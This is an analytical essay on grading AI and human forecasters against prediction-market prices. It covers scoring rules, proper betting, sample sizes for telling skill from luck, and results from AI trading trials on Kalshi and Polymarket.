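Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-seeking firms pay for professional forecasts when the usual error measures, such as the root mean squared error, often rate a naive model about as highly. They found only very weak relationships between these measures and the profits that forecasts could earn. *Professional economic forecasts* (1995) reports an earlier finding that, in an interest-rate setting, profits correlated highly with directional accuracy, which is how often a forecast gets the direction of a change right. These were forecasts of quantities instead of probabilities, but getting the direction right plays the same role as choosing the right side of the price.

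### Where the profit comes from

Hanson's result doesn't apply to order books, but a July 2026 paper presents a betting rule, called proper betting, that works in any prediction market. For a binary question and the Brier score, the rule is to buy 2(p − q) Yes contracts if the forecast p is above the price q, and 2(q − p) No contracts if it is below. A forecaster who says 0.60 when the price is 0.50 buys 0.2 Yes contracts, or 200 if it multiplies all its bets by 1,000.

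If the whole order goes through at price q, the profit is 2(p − q)(x − q), and

2(p − q)(x − q) = [(q − x)² − (p − x)²] + (p − q)².

To check this, note that the bracket factors into (p − q)(2x − p − q). Adding (p − q)² turns the second factor into 2x − 2q. The bracket is the score gap and the rest is the divergence term. On a real order book there is also price impact, so

profit = score gap + divergence term − price impact.

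In the example from Yang and colleagues, the forecaster who gives a probability of 0.90 buys 0.8 Yes contracts and has an expected profit of $0.08, which is the sum of a score gap of −0.08 and a divergence term of 0.16. The forecaster who gives 0.45 buys 0.1 No contracts and has an expected profit of −$0.01, from a score gap of −0.0125 and a divergence term of 0.0025.

Disagreeing with the market increases the divergence term, but a forecaster makes money only if its forecasts tend to differ from the price in the direction of the outcome. Suppose the price is exactly right and a forecaster adds random noise to it. The noise worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by (p − q)² and increases the divergence term by the same amount, so the expected profit is zero before costs.

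The condition for a profit before price impact is therefore that the forecaster trails the market's Brier score by less than the average of (p − q)². This is also the condition, from the previous section, for a mixture of forecast and price to beat the price alone. The mixture with the lowest Brier score gives the forecaster a weight equal to its profit divided by twice the divergence term. Alur and colleagues' system received a weight of about a third in the regression, which implies that it could have made money at the quoted prices even though it was less accurate than the market. Profit from proper betting is evidence that a forecaster has information that the price does not reflect, which is a weaker claim than that the forecaster is more accurate than the price.

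*On the relation between forecast precision and trading profitability of financial analysts* (2013) similarly finds that a more accurate signal always earns a stock analyst more if it is negatively correlated with everyone else's combined signal. If the correlation is positive, the relationship between accuracy and profit is J-shaped, so improving a poor forecast can reduce profits at first. An analyst who learns what other traders already believe becomes more accurate but learns little that isn't already reflected in the price.

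Bet sizes matter most over many questions. Suppose ten contracts all trade at 0.50. On one question, the true probability and the forecast are both 0.90. On each of the other nine, the true probability is 0.40 and the forecast is 0.55. The forecaster's total score gap is +0.05, so it beats the market. If it buys one contract on each question, its expected gain is 0.40 on the first and its expected loss is 0.90 on the rest, for a net loss of 0.50. With proper betting, it buys 0.8 contracts on the first question and 0.1 on each of the others, for an expected profit of 0.23. A positive average score gap guarantees a profit here only if the forecaster bets more where its forecast is further from the price.

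### What the theorems guarantee

The July 2026 paper calls a betting strategy robustly profitable if its expected profit is positive for every combination of forecast, price and true probability in which the forecast differs from the price and scores at least as well. This condition is demanding because nobody observes the true probability.

The first theorem extends the split of profit to every strictly proper score. If G is the curve that generates the score, the bettor buys G′(p) − G′(q) contracts, and the divergence term is the vertical distance at q between the curve and its tangent at p. So proper betting is robustly profitable whenever the divergence term is at least as large as the price impact.

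The order book determines how large an order can be before it breaks that condition. If the price rises in a straight line as the bettor buys, the Brier bet meets the condition as long as it doesn't push the price past the bettor's forecast. In the Brier version of Hanson's market maker, the bet moves the price exactly to p. The price impact is then (p − q)², which cancels the divergence term and leaves the score gap. With a deeper order book, the bettor keeps part of the divergence term.

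A spread makes the test harder to pass, because the forecaster has to beat the price at which it can trade. In the earlier order book, the ask was 0.40 and the displayed probability was 0.37. If the true probability is 0.395, a forecast of 0.41 is closer to it than the displayed 0.37. But a forecaster who acts on that forecast buys at 0.40 and loses half a cent per contract on average.

Under the second theorem, proper betting is essentially the only robustly profitable strategy. Any essentially different strategy has an expected loss in at least one case where the forecast is more accurate than the market price, even if the bets don't move the price. Two strategies are essentially the same if they differ only in scale or by an equal number of contracts on every outcome. A set of one contract on each outcome costs a dollar and pays back a dollar, so adding sets doesn't change the profit.

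For one binary question, the second theorem says little, since a bettor can only choose Yes or No and any bet on the right side will do. It matters more when there are three or more possible outcomes. Consider an election with three candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market price | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Forecast | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| True probability | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

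The forecast is closer to the truth than the prices are. A bettor might reasonably buy contracts on B, the candidate that looks most underpriced, but would lose an average of 2 cents per contract. With proper betting, the bettor buys 0.2 contracts on A, 0.3 on B and 0.5 against C. On average, this loses a little on B but makes 0.138 dollars overall.

The paper also proves that, assuming trades don't move prices, a score is strictly proper exactly when a robustly profitable strategy exists for it. This is a reason to use proper scores that is separate from their role in rewarding honest forecasts. If a benchmark compares forecasts with prices using an improper score, no betting rule can guarantee a profit from a lead on that benchmark.

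These guarantees all apply to expected profit in dollars and do not limit risk. They are also specific to the score. Suppose the true probability is 10%, the price is $0.19 and a forecaster says 2%. The forecaster is slightly closer to the truth than the price, so it beats the market's expected Brier score by 0.0017. With proper betting, it buys 0.34 No contracts at $0.81 each and expects to make $0.03, or 11% of its stake.

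If the same forecaster bets full Kelly, it puts 89% of its wealth on No. Nine times out of ten its wealth grows by 21%, and otherwise it loses 89%. A typical run of ten bets turns 100 dollars into about 58, although the expected gain on each bet is 10%. The log score, which matches full Kelly betting, accounts for this loss. It rates the forecaster 0.054 worse than the market, because it treats 2% as a much more serious error than 19% when the truth is 10%. The Brier score rates the forecaster better than the market, so whether the forecaster is "more accurate" depends on the score used.

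For questions that stay open for weeks, the paper describes two ways to trade. If a bettor holds every contract until the question settles, its profit depends on how close its forecasts were to the truth. If it instead adjusts its position whenever the price moves, the next market price replaces the truth in the formula. A bettor who says 0.60 when the price is 0.50 then makes money if the price goes to 0.55, however the question settles. Trading profit can therefore come from predicting other traders as well as from predicting events.

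### A test on past forecasts

The paper's backtest uses 94,453 forecasts from 18 models, counting different prompts for the same model separately. Each model forecast at least 600 settled events from Kalshi and Polymarket. The backtest pairs every forecast with the bid and ask prices at the time and calculates what several betting rules would have earned.

In the next table, B marks one of several prompts. The figures are percentages of the money staked under proper betting with the Brier score.

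| Model | Score gap | Divergence term | Return | 95% interval for the return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 | 27.4 to 50.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | 16.7 to 42.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | 2.3 to 33.3 |

Claude Fable 5 had the best score gap of the 18 entries, but Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) earned the most because it disagreed with the market more. GPT-5.5 (B) made money even though its forecasts were less accurate than the market prices. By the formula for mixtures, the best combination of the two would have put a weight of about one quarter on its forecasts and three quarters on the prices.

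The result for GPT-5.5 (B) is easy to overrate. Two other prompts for the same model returned +7.3% and −0.2%, neither significantly different from zero. Across the backtest, accuracy predicted profit well. Five entries beat the market on the Brier score, and all five had significantly positive returns. Of the 13 entries that didn't beat the market, only GPT-5.5 (B) had a significantly positive return.

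Bet sizing made a large difference for the accurate models. The returns below, in percent, are derived from the differences the paper reports between bet-sizing rules.

| Betting rule | Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 (B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proper betting (Brier) | 38.9 | 29.0 | 16.8 |
| In proportion to (p − q)/(1 − q) | 14.6 | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| Equal bets on every market | 8.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
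| One bet per event, on the largest disagreement | 8.8 | −19.3 | −3.5 |
| Larger bets on smaller disagreements | −0.3 | −4.6 | −1.8 |
| Full Kelly | −100 | −100 | −100 |

Proper betting clearly beat equal bets for six of the 18 entries. For the other 12, the 95% interval for the difference included zero. This is roughly as expected, since betting more on larger disagreements helps only if those disagreements contain information.

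The Kelly row shouldn't count against Kelly betting, because the formula printed in the paper gives the wrong stake for bets on No. It divides the disagreement by 1 − q for both kinds of bet, but for No it should divide by q. At a price of 0.90, a forecaster who says 0.70 should put 22% of its wealth on No. The printed formula gives 200%, and the backtest allowed borrowing to cover stakes above 100%, which the correct formula never produces. The paper's own figures also suggest a problem with the stakes, because Claude Fable 5 had a positive log-score gap and, by the identity above, correctly sized Kelly bets that settled one at a time would have increased its wealth. The rule in the table's second row uses the same denominator, so it also bets too much on No when prices are high.

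The researchers also built four artificial forecasters to separate accuracy from the pattern of disagreement with the market. They shifted the prices of 27,516 real markets by different amounts, so that all four forecasters had the same Brier score. When this score was worse than the market's, the returns from proper betting ranged from −30% to −77%. The forecaster that mostly stayed close to the price lost the most. It had little divergence to offset its score gap, and it could only score so badly with such small disagreements by being wrong about the direction on most of its bets. When the shared score was better than the market's, the returns ranged from 38% to 49%. These forecasters are extreme, since the one closest to the price had to choose the right side 99.9% of the time to reach the better score. But they show that forecasters with the same Brier score on the same questions can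 earn very different returns.

The backtest's main weakness is that it assumes zero price impact. The simulated bettor pays the spread but can buy any number of contracts at the quoted price. This especially matters for proper betting, because the bettor buys most where the forecast and the price are furthest apart, and some of those prices may be available for only a few contracts.

One market was on whether Dallas would get more than 2 inches of rain in January 2026. Yes traded at 0.98 and No at 0.05 when Gemini 3 put the probability of Yes at 22%. Gemini 3 had detected that the market gave a higher probability to more than 3 inches than to more than 2, which cannot be right. The simulated bet on No returned 1,900%. The paper suggests thin trading as one cause of the inconsistent prices, and a bettor who wanted a thousand contracts at 5 cents might have found only a few for sale. A 26-day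 live trial on Kalshi, which started with $200, included real spreads and fees, but its orders were too small to show what would happen to large ones.

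## How long a record does it take to tell skill from luck?

Suppose a forecaster says 0.60 when the market price is 0.50. If the event happens, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.09 better than the market's, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.11 worse. If the forecaster also makes the proper bet for the Brier score, it buys 0.2 Yes contracts, which gain 10 cents if the event happens and lose 10 cents if it doesn't. The score gap and the profit in dollars each differ by 0.20 between the two outcomes, so luck affects them equally.

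In general, both swing by 2(p − q). A quantity with only two possible values has a standard deviation equal to the distance between them times √(p*(1 − p*)), so the standard deviation of either grade on one question is

2|p − q| × √(p*(1 − p*)).

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive this for the score gap. It also holds for profit, because profit before costs differs from the gap only by the divergence term, (p − q)², which doesn't depend on the outcome.

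If 0.60 is the true probability, the standard deviation is 0.098, while the expected score gap is only 0.01 and the expected profit 0.02. Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n, and the result is called the standard error. A common rule is to collect enough questions that a forecaster with no lead has a 5% chance of passing the test and a forecaster with the supposed lead has an 80% chance. That takes about

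n = 6.2 × variance / mean².

| Grade (forecast and true probability 0.60, price 0.50) | Mean per question | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score gap | 0.010 | 0.098 | 594 |
| Log score gap | 0.020 | 0.199 | 602 |
| Profit on 2(p − q) contracts | 0.020 | 0.098 | 148 |

Telling skill from luck takes about the same number of questions with the Brier score as with the log score. It takes a quarter as many with profit, because a forecaster who states the true probability has an expected profit twice its Brier score gap, with the same noise. The log score gap equals the growth in the logarithm of a Kelly bettor's wealth, so a test of Kelly growth needs as many questions as a test of the log score.

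The shorter test shows only that the forecaster is on the right side of the price. Showing that it is closer to the truth than the price takes the longer record. Expected profit is 2(p − q)(p* − q), and dividing it by the standard deviation of profit cancels p − q, so every forecast on the right side needs the same number of questions to show a profit. A forecaster that says 0.95 on all these questions would also need 148, although its Brier score is much worse than the market's.

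### How many forecasts a benchmark needs

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used the variance formula to plan Foresight Arena. They assumed true probabilities near 0.5 and a forecaster whose forecasts always differ from the price by 0.15. Under these assumptions, detecting a lead of 0.02 in Brier score takes 348 forecasts, and detecting a lead of 0.01 takes four times as many, or 1,392.

Halving the lead quadruples the required number of questions if the forecaster still disagrees with the price by 0.15 but is less accurate. A lead can also be small because the forecaster stays close to the price, which reduces the noise too. For questions near 0.5, the required number is about 6.2 × D / lead², where D is the average of (p − q)². When the forecast equals the true probability, the lead equals D, so the required number is about 6.2 / lead and halving the lead only doubles it.

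| True lead over the market | Score gap, disagreement of 0.15 | Score gap, forecast equals the true probability | Profit, disagreement of 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 348 | 309 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 618 | 132 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 1,237 | 184 |
| 0 | never | never | 275 |

In the last row, the bold forecaster is exactly as accurate as the market, and 275 questions are still enough to show that it makes a profit.

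Real models probably fall between the two score-gap columns. In the previous section's backtest of 18 entries, Claude Fable 5's score gap was about three quarters of its divergence term, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (B)'s was less than half of its own. Both models disagreed with the market more than their accuracy justified.

The figures in the table are also minimums, because they come from a one-sided test, which can detect only a lead over the market. A two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction, needs 27% more questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend at least 140 forecasts before ranking agents, but on their own assumptions that is enough only to detect a lead of about 0.03 or more.

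They also simulated a contest of 350 forecasts per agent. The three simulated agents that based their forecasts on the true probability, with some error, beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, and none of these leads was statistically significant. (The simulated agents carry the names of real models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, but the results say nothing about those models.)

In the simulation, subtracting the market's Brier score from the leading agent's cut the standard error from 0.0099 to 0.0036. Much of the luck in a raw score comes from how many surprises occur, and surprises worsen the market's score too. Subtracting scores also reduces noise when comparing two models on the same questions. The noise in the difference between their Brier scores is proportional to the distance between their forecasts, so a benchmark should compare them question by question instead of comparing two averages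 with separate margins of error.

### Why real trading records are noisier

A trader chooses its own stakes, so a few large bets can outweigh all the others. If each dollar staked carries similar risk, a record gives about as much evidence of skill as N equal bets, where N is the square of the total stake divided by the sum of the squared stakes. For example, 99 bets of $1 and one of $100 give about as much evidence as four equal bets.

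In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) describe a system they built to copy trades from Polymarket accounts with good records. They first ran it with simulated money. After 283 purchases it was about $44 ahead, but it would have lost $12 without one trade on the cryptocurrency ether, which made $56.

Long shots are another source of noise. Buying at 0.50 when the true probability is 0.60 has an expected return of 20%, and so does buying at 0.05 when the true probability is 0.06. If every bet has the same stake, the first trader needs 148 bets to distinguish its profit from luck. The second needs about 3,500, because nearly all of its bets lose and the rest pay 20 times the stake.

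The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Twenty contracts on the states in a presidential election can all win or lose because of one error in the polls. If 350 questions come in groups of ten and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the average is as noisy as one from about 95 independent questions.

Jia and Sun simulated traders whose skill they knew, to see how often a statistical test would misjudge them. When the test did not account for links between questions, 12.5% to 39.4% of the traders it labeled skilled had no skill. Grouping linked questions correctly and applying a strict correction for the number of traders reduced this to 0.4% to 0.6%. This is a best case, because Jia and Sun knew which questions were linked.

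Fees reduce a trader's expected profit without reducing the noise in its results, so telling skill from luck takes more bets. Polymarket charged up to about 3.7 cents on the one-dollar orders that Jia and Sun list. Suppose a trader buys at 0.50 when the true probability is 0.55, for an expected return of 10% before fees. The trader needs about 610 bets to show a profit without fees and about 1,540 with a 3.7% fee.

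Compounding also exaggerates luck. Suppose a Kelly bettor starts with $100 and correctly gives each event a probability of 0.60 when the price is 0.50. It stakes a fifth of its wealth on each bet. After 100 bets it has about $5,700 if it won 65 and $99 if it won 55, and both results are within about one standard deviation of the expected 60 wins. With a fixed stake of $1 per bet, it would have gained $30 with 65 wins and $10 with 55. Although every bet is favourable, the Kelly bettor has about an 18% chance of being behind after 100 bets. Grading by the logarithm of final wealth removes the exaggeration but leaves the chance of a loss unchanged.

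Finally, some of a trader's profit may depend on how the grader values contracts that haven't settled. In the first section's order book, valuing contracts at the midpoint instead of the bid would halve the immediate loss on a purchase. About $5 of the $44 in Jia and Sun's simulation came from open positions.

### The error in a Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio adjusts profit for risk but not for luck. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the size of the error. For independent, normally distributed returns, the standard error, as given in slides from the finance group QWAFAFEW (2017), is

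√((1 + SR²/2) / n),

where SR is the ratio for a single bet or period and n is the number of them. The human in the first section's three-question example had a Sharpe ratio of 1.52. The formula gives a standard error of 0.85, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 3.2. Three bets are really too few to use the formula at all, as it is an approximation for large samples.

For small Sharpe ratios, the standard error is close to 1/√n. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* explains that multiplying the ratio by √n gives the t-statistic, the usual measure of whether an average differs from zero. Testing whether a trader's Sharpe ratio is above zero is therefore the same as testing whether its average return is above zero, and takes the same number of bets. Even ten years of returns can leave a wide margin of error. The same source gives a 95% interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for the US stock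 market's annual ratio, based on returns from 2011 to 2020.

Returns on event contracts aren't normally distributed. The QWAFAFEW slides include Mertens's extension of Lo's formula, which gives a larger standard error when gains are frequent and small and losses are rare and large. For a trader who pays 0.95 for contracts with a true probability of 0.96, the standard error is about 12% larger than under Lo's formula.

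A bigger problem is that a short record may contain no losses. The chance that 20 of these bets all win is 44%. The returns are then identical, so their standard deviation is zero and the Sharpe ratio is infinite. If each bet's true probability of winning were 0.94, the trader would lose money on average but still have a 29% chance of a perfect record.

Lo also found that correlation between one month's returns and the next can inflate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by up to 65%, and that correcting for it can greatly change how funds rank. A similar problem could arise in a thin market where prices update slowly, because one piece of news would produce several days of steady gains.

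These results are old, but many analysts still ignore them. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) call the usual practice routinely flawed. The first of the five mistakes they list is reporting a Sharpe ratio without its statistical significance.

### Picking the best of many

The tests so far apply to a forecaster chosen before anyone saw the results. A leaderboard draws attention to whoever came first, which partly selects for luck. The best of 10 traders with no skill finishes on average 1.5 standard deviations above the group's mean. The best of 100 finishes 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2 above.

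These lucky winners fare differently on profit and on the score gap. Suppose every question has a price of 0.50 and a true probability of 0.50, and 100 traders disagree with the price by the same amount but in random directions on 350 questions. The table shows the expected average result per question for the best of the 100.

| Size of disagreement | Best score gap | Best profit from proper betting |
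| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | +0.004 | +$0.007 |
| 0.15 | −0.002 | +$0.020 |
| 0.30 | −0.050 | +$0.040 |

Disagreeing with the market at random doesn't lower a trader's expected profit, before fees, but larger disagreements lead to larger bets and so to larger lucky wins. A leaderboard of dollar profits therefore tends to favour traders who disagreed strongly and got lucky. Ranking by return on the money staked removes this advantage, since the best trader returns about 13% in all three rows, but it doesn't penalise large disagreements. The score gap does, by (p − q)² per question on average, though it takes many questions for the penalty to outweigh luck. Over 50 questions, the best of the traders who disagree by 0.15 would still beat the market's Brier score by about 0.03.

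Proper scores can also put a less accurate forecaster first when the field is large. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 0.30. The most accurate contestants never won. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, even though a contestant had about a 75% chance of beating a given rival whose typical error was 0.05 larger.

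This happens because the best contestants give almost identical forecasts and so get similar scores. If every true probability is 0.5, a perfect forecaster's squared errors always add up to 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random can expect a total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1. That person has about a 15% chance of doing better than the perfect forecaster, so in a contest with hundreds of such people, some will almost certainly do better.

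The paradox disappeared when even the best contestants had substantial errors, but the winner was still often not among the very best. Aldous also doubts that real contestants make independent errors, since they read the same news. The same objection applies to language models trained on similar text. A hundred models that share most of their mistakes offer fewer chances for a lucky winner than a hundred independent ones.

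One remedy is to register forecasts in advance. In Foresight Arena, an agent submits a cryptographic code computed from its forecasts and a secret number, then reveals the forecasts after the deadline so that anyone can check that they match the code. This prevents agents from changing their forecasts later or copying each other's. But a developer can still enter 100 versions of an agent under different addresses and advertise the best one, because anyone with an Ethereum address can take part.

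To judge whether the best of many entrants is skilled or lucky, the grader has to count every entrant, including those that dropped out. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of entrants. With 100 entrants, the best one needs a result 3.3 standard errors above zero instead of 1.6, and the number of forecasts needed to detect a lead of 0.02 rises from 348 to about 960.

With 18 entries in the backtest, this correction requires a return about 2.8 standard errors above zero. Judging by the printed intervals, GPT-5.5 (B)'s return was only 2.1 standard errors above zero, so it could easily be the luckiest of several entries with little or no skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) and Claude Fable 5 were well above the threshold, at about 6.5 and 4.4 standard errors. The correction is somewhat too strict here because several entries were the same model with different prompts, but GPT-5.5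 (B) would still miss a threshold adjusted for that.

Testing the winner on a second period is the most convincing remedy, because luck doesn't carry over to new questions and the new results played no part in selecting the winner. Polymarket's public records allow such tests on human and automated traders. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes one by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, covering 1.72 million accounts. For each account, they kept the events, prices, sizes and times of its trades, but randomly switched between buying and selling, and recalculated the profit 10,000 times. They switched all the trades on an event together to account for links between bets on the same event. They called an account a skilled winner if fewer than 5% of the random versions made at least as much profit.

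About 3.1% of accounts qualified as skilled winners, while another 29% made money without passing the test. The 3.1% alone isn't evidence of skill, because a 5% threshold can let through up to 5% of unskilled traders. Stronger evidence is that 44% of the skilled winners passed again on events held out of the first test. If luck alone gives a 5% chance of passing the second time, at least about 41% of them were skilled. But the held-out events were chosen at random, not from a later period, so the result doesn't show that the skill lasts.

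High earnings alone were a poor guide to skill. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, the study found that only 12% of the most profitable accounts were skilled, and about 60% of the lucky winners later started losing money.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) did split the record by time, for Polymarket accounts that bet on when events would happen through sets of contracts with different deadlines. Of 13,241 accounts, 7.8% made a significant profit on timing at the 5% level, and an estimated 1.4% to 3.8% had true skill. Of the accounts with a significant profit in the earlier half of the data, 22.5% had one again in the later half, compared with 9.0% of the others. For bets on whether events would happen at all, which are closer to what AI benchmarks test, the estimated share with true skill was almost zero.

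Even a second period of results can mislead if it includes inactive accounts. Jia and Sun found that past profit and trading activity improved predictions of whether a Polymarket account would make money the next week, reducing the Brier score from 0.249 to 0.228. Much of the apparent persistent skill was the difference between active and inactive accounts. When they left out accounts with a profit of exactly zero in the first week, the score improved only from 0.248 to 0.247.

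### Do past scores or past profits pick better forecasters?

Johnstone (2007), in *Economic Darwinism*, simulated a betting market in which a bookmaker set prices, anonymous gamblers queued to bet, and rival analysts published probabilities. Brier and log scores were more likely to rank the analysts correctly than were the profits each would have made from Kelly bets. A gambler who wanted to maximise future profits did better to follow the analyst with the best past score than the one with the highest past profits.

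Johnstone's finding is compatible with the finding that profit needs a quarter of the questions, because Johnstone's is about which of several forecasters is better and the other is about whether one forecaster's profit is above zero. Suppose the price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.60, and two forecasters say 0.60 and 0.70. With proper betting, the first earns an average of 2 cents per question and the second 4 cents. The less accurate forecaster earns more because it bets more on the right side, and a longer record makes its lead more certain. The accurate forecaster's Brier score is better by an average of 0.01 per question.

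Kelly bets don't have this flaw if there is no spread, since the logarithm of wealth then follows the log score exactly. Hanson, on the blog Overcoming Bias, attributes Johnstone's result to the spread. Forecasts between the bid and the ask all earn zero profit but get different scores. In favour of profit, Hanson adds that forecasters can advertise whichever score makes them look best, while it is much harder to be selective about trading profits.

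Betting does better when forecasts change over time. In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026), models bet against each other during a game at a price that balances their bets, so there is no spread. In one example, Bob gives the home team chances of 80%, 50%, 50% and 80% at the start of the four quarters, and Alice gives 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. The home team wins, and both forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.145. But Alice settled on 80% a quarter before Bob, and she wins $9.45 of his $50.

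Beuoy then simulated 10,000 games, each played to 100 points, with a correct model betting against one that overreacts to the last ten points. The correct model ended with more money in 96% of games, had the better average Brier score in 80%, and had the better average log score in 73%. Both scores compare every forecast in a game with the same final result, whereas betting profit also depends on how the forecasts change during the game, so a model that swings for no reason loses money by repeatedly buying high and selling low.

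Betting didn't always have the advantage. In single games between models with different fixed estimates of the chance of winning a point, betting was more accurate in 50 of 110 pairings and the scores were more accurate in 46. When the models carried their money from game to game over five games, betting was more accurate in 98. These results apply to repeated forecasts of one outcome in a market without costs, so they don't overturn Johnstone's results.

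The best evidence on people comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The organisers randomly assigned new participants either to trade with play money or to state probabilities and receive Brier scores. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly each group's rankings correlated from one nine-month season to the next. The correlation was 0.20 for traders ranked by earnings and 0.38 for forecasters ranked by Brier score. If skill is stable, a ranking by earnings would need about two and a half seasons to be as reliable as a ranking by Brier score after one season. The researchers had expected Brier scores to be more reliable, because a single large bet can determine much of a trader's gain or loss.

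Earnings worked better for identifying the very best forecasters. Each season, the project promoted the top 2% of each group to superforecaster status. In the third season, when all superforecasters worked in teams and received Brier scores, those promoted for earnings did about as well as those promoted for scores. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that markets and scored forecasts are about equally good at finding elite forecasters.

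That conclusion is less secure than the one about rankings. Only 21 of the superforecasters had just qualified through the markets. Their average Brier score was 0.005 better than that of people promoted for their individual scores (standard error 0.009), so the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.023 better to 0.013 worse. For comparison, superforecasters who had already spent a season in the elite teams were only 0.025 better than those promoted for their individual scores. Team members also shared information, which probably made their scores more alike regardless of skill.

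## What have AI models earned as traders?

AI models have lost money in most public trading trials. The trials are short, and their results depend on trading costs and bet sizes as well as forecasts, so the losses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem.

### Six models on Kalshi

In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues gave each of six models $10,000 of real money to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its own positions and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could search the web, keep notes and place orders that traded immediately, but couldn't leave limit orders in the book. All six models chose from the same 29 series of contracts, and none could put more than 15% of its account into one market. From 9 February the models also had real money on Polymarket, where they could search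 the whole site for markets.

| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return to 14 Feb | Kalshi return from 15 Feb | Kalshi return, all 57 days | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | 95 | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | 18 | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | 127 | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | 86 | −2.7% |
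| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | 155 | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 0 | 0.0% |

The returns from 15 February are percentages of what each account still held at that point, and follow from the columns on either side.

All six models lost money on Kalshi in both phases of the trial, but their ranking almost reversed from one phase to the next. The two models that lost most in the first 34 days lost least in the other 23. Grok 4.20, which had made 10.9% in a 23-day run before the trial, went from the smallest loss to the second largest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread between models to systematic differences rather than luck, which is hard to reconcile with this reversal. Their main evidence is that the models' win rates, which ranged from 15.4% of settled positions for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51.9% for Grok 4.20, ranked them in much the same order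 over the whole trial as over the first phase. But the whole trial includes the first phase, so the two rankings were bound to be similar.

The trial's 2,916 trades were also not all independent bets. Weather contracts made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions, so the six models were often betting on the same temperatures. On 11 February, Grok 4.20 lost 9% of its account in about five hours when several linked positions lost value at once.

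Trading costs may explain much of the loss. Zhang and colleagues put typical spreads at 2 to 5 cents, and the models sold between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement. A model that buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 loses 4%, and if it does that with its whole account five times, it loses about 18% even if none of its forecasts were bad. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much money each model turned over, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from trading costs and how much from bad forecasts. The trial shows that these models, with this prompt and these tools, lost money on these contracts, but not that their probabilities were worse than the market's.

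Four newer models traded simulated money for three days in March. The best result was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6.0% gain on Polymarket. However, the simulation filled every order, while the exchanges often rejected the live models' orders because nobody would trade at that price.

### Why did the models lose less on Polymarket?

Zhang and colleagues report that, over the weeks when the models traded on both sites, the average loss was 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. The Kalshi figure seems to be a mistake, because it equals the average Kalshi loss over all 57 days for the five models that traded on Polymarket. From 15 February onwards, the closest match to the shared period that the published results allow, those five lost an average of about 12.5% on Kalshi and 1.4% on Polymarket. The reported Polymarket average is lower because it includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which never traded there. The five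 models' average loss on Kalshi was still about nine times as large as on Polymarket.

The five models lost less on Polymarket than on Kalshi partly because they traded less, averaging a little over three trades a day each, compared with about ten on Kalshi. They also lost less per trade, about $1.40 compared with $4 on Kalshi. Each difference reduced their losses by roughly a factor of three.

The smaller loss per trade could come from smaller stakes, better prices or a better choice of markets. Polymarket's search tools screened out markets with little trading, which probably meant narrower spreads, and the models weren't limited to a list dominated by weather. But some results look more like the effect of small stakes than of good choices. GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% of its settled positions on Polymarket but lost just 0.1% of its account, so it must have risked little money, bought very cheap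 contracts or made up the losses by selling other positions early. Grok 4.20 lost more, 1.9%, despite winning 71.4% of its settled positions.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate market choice from pricing. Doing so would require the same models to trade the same contracts on both sites. Publishing the dollars staked on each site would show whether the models had less at risk.

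### Prophet Arena's leaderboards

Prophet Arena removes most of these complications by simulating the bets. Yang and colleagues' published results cover 1,367 Kalshi events that settled before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. None of the 23 models broke even. The table shows results for the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, with 95% margins of error.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average payout per dollar |
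| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 0.899 ± 0.043 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 0.909 ± 0.101 |
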